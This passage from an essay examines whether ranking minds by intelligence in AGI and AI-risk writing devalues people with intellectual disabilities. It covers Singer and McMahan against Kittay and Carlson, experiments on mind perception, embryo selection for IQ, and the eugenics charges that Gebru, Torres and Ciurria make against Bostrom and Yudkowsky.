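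Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn that fellow sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating AGI thinking as more uniform than it is. Bostrom, for example, does not think that a machine needs general intelligence to match or surpass humans, so criticism of the well-educated adult as a yardstick does not automatically apply to him. A later paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), lists "Presuming Value-Neutrality" and "Normalized Exclusion" among six traps that talk of AGI makes worse.

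If they are right, nobody can defend a ranking of minds as value-free. But valuing an ability is different from valuing the people who have it. Nearly everyone thinks sight is good, and eye charts reflect that judgment, but it does not follow that blind people's lives are worth less. The "capability, not worth" defence needs only this distinction, which holds even if intelligence is a thick concept.

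### The argument from ability to moral status

Some philosophers do connect mental ability with moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake. The best-known are Peter Singer, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), and *Practical Ethics* (1979), and Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). They differ on details, but their argument about killing runs roughly as follows:

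1. How wrong it is to kill a being depends on that being's own characteristics, not on its species.
2. Killing a typical adult human is worse than killing an animal because of the human's mental capacities, such as self-awareness, reasoning and having plans for the future.
3. Some people with profound intellectual disabilities have these capacities to no greater degree than some animals do.
4. So killing one of these people is, in itself, no worse than killing one of those animals.

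The phrase "in itself" excludes other reasons against killing, such as the grief of the person's family. Singer and McMahan use the argument mainly to show that people should treat animals much better, but McMahan accepts that it also lowers the status of some humans. Neither makes all moral concern depend on intelligence. Singer holds that equal pain matters equally whoever feels it, and that a high IQ does not entitle one person to use another.

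The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has a profound intellectual disability, replied in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005). She rejects the first step, arguing that people have moral status partly because of their relationships, and that every human being is some mother's child. She also doubts that philosophers know enough to assert the third step. Sesha does not speak, but she loves music and is affectionate with the people around her, and someone who had read only a list of her deficits would know little about her.

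McMahan answers that relationships give special duties only to the people in them. A mother has strong reasons to protect her daughter, but they do not explain why a stranger must treat the daughter as an equal, or why an owner's love for a dog does not give the dog the same status. Kittay can reply that strangers have a duty to respect the mother's relationship too, because nobody can care for a child properly in a society that treats the child as worthless. This is a good reason to protect people with profound disabilities, but it seems to make their protection depend on someone else's love.

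Licia Carlson, in *The Faces of Intellectual Disability* (2010), questions why philosophers bring up people with intellectual disabilities at all. They often appear in ethics only as a comparison for animals, in arguments meant to benefit the animals, and the writers seldom consult anyone who knows them. She also shows that institutions and testers have redrawn the category of "intellectual disability" many times. Her criticism is a reason to distrust confident claims about what a whole group cannot do, though it does not refute any of the four steps.

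Flynn (2025), building on Carlson, explains in *Denaturalizing Cognitive Disability* that dehumanisation combines seeing someone as outside the human community with seeing them as worth less, and that people then stop recognising abuse as abuse. Flynn describes three forms of dehumanisation: treating people as objects, animals or children. Goddard's grades, which gave adults a "mental age" of seven, resemble the third. Flynn adds that others treat people with cognitive disabilities as radically different, with little regard for how much they differ from one another. A philosopher may intend an argument to cover a few people with profound disabilities, while readers apply it to everyone with the diagnosis.

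### Who accepts the missing premise

Accepting all four steps does not justify ranking everyone's worth by intelligence. McMahan thinks that people above a threshold of mental capacity have equal status, however much their abilities differ. Most people diagnosed with an intellectual disability have a mild one. They reason, plan and think about their own lives, so they would be above any plausible threshold. Concluding that Einstein matters more than the village idiot requires the much stronger premise that worth keeps rising with intelligence.

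The definitions of AGI do not use this premise, and a central claim in AI-risk writing is hard to reconcile with the idea that a smarter mind is a better one. Bostrom and many others hold that an agent can be extremely intelligent and still have worthless goals. His example is a machine that tries to fill the world with paperclips. It would be far above Einstein on the scale, but the example is meant to show that humans should stop anyone from building it.

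Some AI-risk writers have explicitly separated ability from worth. In *The Parable of the Talents* (2015), Scott Alexander describes doing well in English with little effort and badly in calculus despite working hard, while his brother far surpassed him at the piano. He argues that people differ in natural ability and that this is a reason not to judge anyone by it, because if success depended only on effort, everyone who failed would be to blame. He thinks that denying that intelligence is innate can be crueller to people who have less of it than saying so, which critics of IQ research often consider an insult. His examples are far from profound disability, but his argument against judging people by natural ability applies there too.

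Others come closer to arguing from ability to status. Singer helped inspire effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and funds much of the work on AI risk. In a 2014 Facebook discussion, Yudkowsky argued that pigs probably do not suffer in the way that matters morally, because they lack the reflective self-awareness that suffering requires. His argument is about who is conscious and does not rank conscious beings by worth. But it raises the same question as Singer's third step, since some people with profound disabilities may lack this self-awareness too.

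Writers on the welfare of AI systems also use intelligence as a sign of moral status. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) scores AI systems from 1 to 3 on each of five traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, ability to deal with an environment, ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. He then squares the total and divides it by 225 to get a "degree of mindedness". A system that scores 3 on every trait gets 100%. If its intelligence score were 1 instead, it would get 13² / 225, or about 75%.

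Shiller chose these traits because they make a system look like something with moral status, but he does not claim they give it that status. An unintelligent system with a coherent personality and the ability to learn could still qualify. He also does not apply the formula to people. Someone who did would rank people with intellectual disabilities as less "minded", and would need a separate argument to show that this ranking affects what anyone owes them.

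### Experiments on intelligence and moral standing

Shiller remarks that people's views about the moral status of animals closely follow how intelligent they think the animals are. Piazza and Loughnan tested this in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (2016) by varying how intelligent they said a pig, a tapir and a fictional species were. Participants gave the tapir and the fictional animal higher moral standing when told they were intelligent. The same information made no difference for pigs, which many of the participants ate.

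A character's capacity to feel seems to matter more than its capacity to think when people judge whom they want to avoid harming. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a robot and a man in a persistent vegetative state. The answers varied along two dimensions, experience (such as feeling pain and hunger) and agency (such as planning and self-control). The wish to avoid harming a character correlated at 0.85 with its perceived experience, but at only 0.26 with its perceived agency.

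The most relevant study for disabled people is *Humans First* (2022), by Caviola, Schubert and colleagues. In six experiments with 2,217 participants, they tested whether people put humans before animals because of humans' greater mental capacities or simply because they are human. Most participants still favoured the humans when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities, a view closer to Kittay's than to Singer's. Other things being equal, participants gave more moral weight to individuals with higher capacities, but capacities mattered less to them for humans than for animals.

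In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 participants how wrong it would be to harm AIs that varied in 11 features, including intelligence. Every feature made harm seem more wrong, but the largest effects came from having a human-like body and from social qualities such as expressing emotion and cooperating.

None of these experiments showed participants a text about AI risk or a diagram that ranks minds, so they do not establish whether such material changes how readers see people with intellectual disabilities. They do suggest that many readers already give intelligence some moral weight, though few would let it count for more than being human. A writer who ranks minds therefore cannot assume that every reader will separate ability from worth, and has good reason to state the difference explicitly, as Alexander does.

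## Raising human IQ as a goal: the charge of eugenics

Some people who warn that machines could become far more intelligent than Einstein would also like to raise human intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who both write about AI risk, have calculated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing among embryos. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics" when parents choose it and no state imposes it. Gebru, Torres and the philosopher Mich Ciurria think it matters more that the practice is eugenics than that parents choose it.

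### How much embryo selection could raise IQ

In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos, and doctors usually transfer only one or two to the womb. A laboratory can first read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the average gain from choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ instead of a random one. Their calculation amounts to:

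gain = i(n) × 15 × √(*v* / 2)

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *i*(*n*) is how far the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and *v* is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves *v* because genetic variation among full siblings is about half that in the whole population.

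Shulman and Bostrom assumed that a score could predict half of the variation, so the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is 1.54 standard deviations above the average, a gain of about 11.5 points. Choosing the best of two gains 4.2 points and choosing the best of a hundred gains 18.8, so each extra embryo adds less.

No score was that good in 2014. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used genetic data from 2016–2017 to put *v* at about a third, which sets an upper limit of 9 points for ten embryos. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used existing scores and found an average gain of about 2.5 points. They also found that in most of the large families they studied, the grown child with the highest score for height was not the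 tallest.

Companies now promise larger gains. According to a commenter on the online magazine Aporia, a tool on the website of the embryo-screening company Herasight shows a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, if the chosen embryo implants. By the formula, a gain that large requires a genetic score that predicts about 18% of the variation in IQ. With the same score, choosing among five embryos would yield about 5 points.

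Independent geneticists are more cautious. Polygenic scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences in the general population, because part of their predictive power comes from family circumstances that siblings share. They are also less accurate for people without European ancestry. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said that screening embryos with these scores was not yet appropriate for clinical use.

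Much larger gains would require a technique described in the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom put the limit for ten rounds at 130 IQ points. Without this technology, they expected embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

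### Smarter people to make AI safe

Yudkowsky has argued in interviews that humanity should stop building more powerful AI and use the time to make some people intelligent enough to work out how to control it. On this view, the problem is too hard for today's researchers, and a small rise in average IQ would produce many more exceptional ones. If the average rose by 7 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would increase from about 1.3 to 5.7 in a thousand.

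Bostrom has made a similar case for science in general, in a passage that a reader quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If a safe drug improved thinking by 1%, nobody would notice the difference in one person, but giving it to all of the world's 10 million scientists would help research as much as adding 100,000 scientists.

The AI version of this argument has a serious timing problem. A child born from an embryo chosen today would start doing research in about 2050, so the plan depends on halting AI development for decades. More intelligent people could also build dangerous AI faster. Bostrom himself holds that high intelligence can serve any goal, and that applies to human researchers too.

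Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that life on Earth will end if companies succeed in making AI smarter than humans at everything. Their main demand in the book is an international halt, and the case for a halt does not depend on raising anyone's IQ.

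The plan to breed better researchers treats intelligence as a means of avoiding a disaster, and the argument for it does not depend on the premise that a person's worth rises with intelligence. Similarly, a town that is short of surgeons can train more without thinking less of its bus drivers.

### Gebru and Torres's argument

Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman machines fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve reasoning. Longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

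Jaiswal (2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres begin by dividing eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton and declined in the 1970s. It worked by controlling who had children, so it took generations. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to "improve" people within a single generation.

They then argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other six movements are closely connected to it. The main link between eugenics and transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He wrote in 1950 that humanity would begin a new kind of existence once enough people could "believe in transhumanism".

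Gebru and Torres also argue that the TESCREAL movements inherited eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes along with their ideas. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, lists ableism among these attitudes, along with racism, xenophobia, classism and sexism. As evidence, Gebru and Torres quote prominent members of the movements and point to their support for Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. They also trace the movements' preoccupation with IQ to the first eugenicists. They conclude that these beliefs drive the race to build AGI, and that this race already harms marginalised people.

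Descent from eugenics alone cannot support this conclusion. Galton and his fellow eugenicist Karl Pearson also developed correlation and regression, and using those methods to study house prices is not eugenic. The history is a reason to check whether the old attitudes survive in what transhumanists say and do now.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan agrees that the label can reveal shared assumptions, much as "liberal democracy" describes what Republicans and Democrats have in common. Gebru and Torres say that not everyone working towards AGI holds these views, so the objection applies more to Torres's articles than to their joint paper. It also does not defend people who hold several of the beliefs, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky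 do.

Torres's Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023) gives examples of these attitudes. Many concern race. The one most directly about disability is Peter Singer's view, in a 1985 book, that some infants with severe disabilities should be killed, which Torres calls eugenics "of the darkest sort". Others concern intelligence. Torres quotes Zoe Cremer, a critic of effective altruism, who reports that its members introduce one another as intelligent, treat the cleverest people's time as precious and sometimes ask about IQ in surveys. People with intellectual disabilities would have little standing in such a community, whatever its members believe about moral worth.

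Torres also quotes a 2012 exercise in which Yudkowsky, asked to design a eugenics programme, suggested taxing or paying parents according to how much their child was likely to cost or benefit society. Torres acknowledges that this was fiction and not a serious proposal. But under such a scheme, the parents of a girl with Down syndrome would probably be taxed, and it would be hard to persuade her that the tax was a judgment only of her abilities and not of her worth.

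### Bostrom's email and "dysgenic pressures"

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, wrote to an Extropian mailing list that Black people were "more stupid" than white people and used a racial slur. In an apology, Bostrom (2023) repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive, but left it to others to debate whether genes play any part in group differences. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* noted that the apology reproduced the slur in full. Oxford University investigated and told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

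Bostrom used the "capability, not worth" defence in the email, so the email is also a test of that defence. He wrote that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly, and that he was only making a claim about average IQ. The disclaimer did not make the message less demeaning, because calling people stupid is still an insult when the writer adds that stupidity has nothing to do with worth.

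In *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals*, published in Biopolitical Philosophy, Ciurria responded to the news about the email. She wrote that Bostrom warns in his current work of "dysgenic pressures", in which people with lower IQs have more children than intelligent people and so threaten humanity's survival. She also wrote that he hopes to increase "eugenic pressures" to produce an intellectually superior race.

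The passage she means is from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which lists "dysgenic" pressures among the ways that humanity might survive but never reach a higher level of technology. Bostrom says that advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that such people seem to have fewer children in some places. He then says there is no need to worry, because IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, parents would soon be able to choose genes linked to intelligence, and evolution is too slow to have much effect before other developments make the question irrelevant.

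He ranks this danger third of the four he names in its category and thinks the whole category is much less likely than a sudden disaster that ends humanity. He does not call for "eugenic pressures". Torres's 2023 article also quotes the passage without its caveats.

But Ciurria is partly right. "Dysgenic" was a standard word in the literature that defended forced sterilisation, and Bostrom presents genetic choice by parents as helpful. He treats births to less intelligent parents as a possible loss to civilisation, even though he judges the loss too slow to matter. Torres reports that Bostrom repeated the claim about IQ and fertility in a 2017 book chapter with his colleague Anders Sandberg.

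### Equal dignity for unequal abilities

Bostrom's main answer to the charge of devaluing people is in a paper on a different dispute. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama feared that if some people were enhanced, others, perhaps including people with intellectual disabilities, would lose their equal standing. Bostrom's reply, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), separates two meanings of "dignity": moral status, which is the right to a basic level of respect, and excellence, which people have to very different degrees.

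Posthumans, people whose abilities technology has raised far above ours, could have dignity in both senses without taking moral status away from others. Modern societies already protect people with very different abilities under the same laws. Bostrom points out that when Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, nobody else lost theirs.

This shows that a ranking of ability need not become a ranking of status. It is weaker evidence that one won't become the other, because groups have sometimes won inclusion by distancing themselves from people with intellectual disabilities. In the 1890s, American suffragists complained that the law put women in the same class as "idiots" and "lunatics", which assumed that excluding the latter groups was acceptable.

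Some of Bostrom's wording is inconsistent with equal dignity. He writes that most of the inhabitants of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* have "various degrees of engineered mental retardation", and later calls them "subhuman rather than posthuman". He was condemning the society that stunted them, and he had their emotional and moral faculties in mind as well as their intelligence. Even so, a reader with an intellectual disability could reasonably ask whether he would also call her "subhuman".

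### Torres on replacing humanity

Torres makes a different charge in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 2025), an article on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Torres argues that the two men object to humanity being replaced only if what replaces it is worse. Torres calls this "digital eugenics" and considers it more extreme than the old kind, which tried to improve the human species rather than replace it.

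The article quotes Yudkowsky saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy life, though he added that we don't face that choice. If the remark devalues anyone, it devalues every living human, whatever their IQ.

In a remark more relevant to disability, Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have an ordinary human child once a "transhuman" one was possible, and compared the ordinary child to "a very crippled child". He was asking which child to create, and he said that people already alive could refuse upgrades to their brains. But the comparison depends on the listener agreeing that nobody should choose to have a disabled child. It devalues disabled people in the expressive sense, much as "village idiot" does.

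Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doubts that anyone is close to building one. Torres also rejects transhumanism entirely, so a person can accept the central claim about AI risk without wanting to enhance anyone.

### Ciurria's case for keeping intellectual disability

Ciurria's objection does not depend on Bostrom's email or his passage on dysgenics. She argues that transhumanists want to eliminate intellectual disability, and therefore people with intellectual disabilities. In her view, disability is a category that societies create, not something inherently bad. She describes intellectual disability as a form of human diversity that brings many people good experiences, relationships and solidarity, and argues that removing it would destroy something valuable.

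Some evidence supports part of this. When Skotko and colleagues surveyed 284 Americans with Down syndrome in 2011, nearly 99% said they were happy with their lives. The researchers found them through Down syndrome organisations, and people with profound disabilities could not have filled in the questionnaire. But the result counts against the assumption that a low IQ makes for a miserable life.

Ciurria's step from eliminating a disability to eliminating people is less secure. Iodized salt prevents intellectual disability in children whose mothers would otherwise have had too little iodine. The same children are born either way, so nobody is eliminated, and few people would find this insulting. Some causes of intellectual disability also bring seizures or early death, which more accepting attitudes would not prevent. Embryo selection is different because it determines which of several possible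 children will exist, rather than improving anyone's life.

She also argues that science could never get rid of disability, because people without enhancements would become the new disabled class. For example, testers set the average IQ at 100, so if everyone gained 30 points and the testers updated their norms, about 2% of people would still score below 70. They might manage their money and read contracts without help, and so not meet today's criteria for a diagnosis of intellectual disability. But schools and employers could easily raise their expectations too.

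### What selection says about people

The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, gave the best-known version of the expressivist objection, that selecting against a trait sends a hurtful message to people who have it. She argued that when prospective parents who want a child reject a particular fetus because of a diagnosis, they let one trait stand for the whole person and decide they don't need to know anything else about the child.

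The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that people can want to avoid a disability without thinking that disabled people should not exist. A couple may worry about money, or about who will care for their son after they die. James Lindemann Nelson, another philosopher, argued that a private decision does not have a settled meaning the way a sentence does, so parents who stop at three children are not insulting fourth children.

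These replies work better for private decisions than for public rules. Heidi Crowter, a British woman with Down syndrome, challenged the law that allows abortion up to birth in cases of serious disability, when the usual limit is 24 weeks. She said she took the law to mean that her life was less valuable than other people's. In 2022 the Court of Appeal rejected her case, holding that such a perception does not by itself interfere with a person's rights. The ruling settled the legal question but did not show that her interpretation was wrong.

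Frank Stephens, an American with Down syndrome, told a congressional committee in 2017 that his life was worth living. He urged the committee to fund research that would help people with the condition instead of trying to eliminate them. Crowter and Stephens were talking about Down syndrome and abortion, not about choosing embryos for higher IQ.

The objection is weaker when the aim is a higher IQ. Suppose a couple has ten embryos with predicted IQs between 90 and 112 and chooses the highest. None of the other nine has a diagnosis, so if the choice insults anyone, it insults nearly everyone rather than people with intellectual disabilities in particular. The choice also has little to do with severe intellectual disability, which usually comes from new mutations, chromosomal conditions or injuries that a polygenic score for IQ would mostly miss.

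Mild intellectual disability, unlike severe disability, is often the low end of ordinary variation in IQ. Reichenberg and colleagues (2016) found that siblings of people with mild intellectual disability had an average IQ of about 87, while siblings of people with severe disability averaged almost 100. If selection raised every child's IQ by 7 points, the share of people scoring below 70 on today's norms would fall from about 2.3% to 0.7%. So parents who only wanted a cleverer child would collectively also make mild intellectual disability rarer.

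Businesses have sometimes stated the message openly. In 2018 the American company Genomic Prediction offered to flag embryos whose predicted IQ was low enough to count as a disability, but would not identify those with a high predicted IQ. It evidently thought customers and critics would accept screening out disability more readily than selecting for high IQ.

Defenders answer that parents choose freely. *The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement* argues that a "new eugenics" based on consent cannot be compared with past atrocities. Consent removes the worst feature of the old programmes, but parents' free choices can still change a population. Denmark has offered prenatal screening to every pregnant woman since 2004, and more than 95% of those who receive a diagnosis of Down syndrome end the pregnancy. Danes with the condition still have a right to health care and support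 at school. To show that selection leads to worse treatment, researchers would have to find that this support shrinks or neighbours grow less friendly as fewer people with the condition are born.
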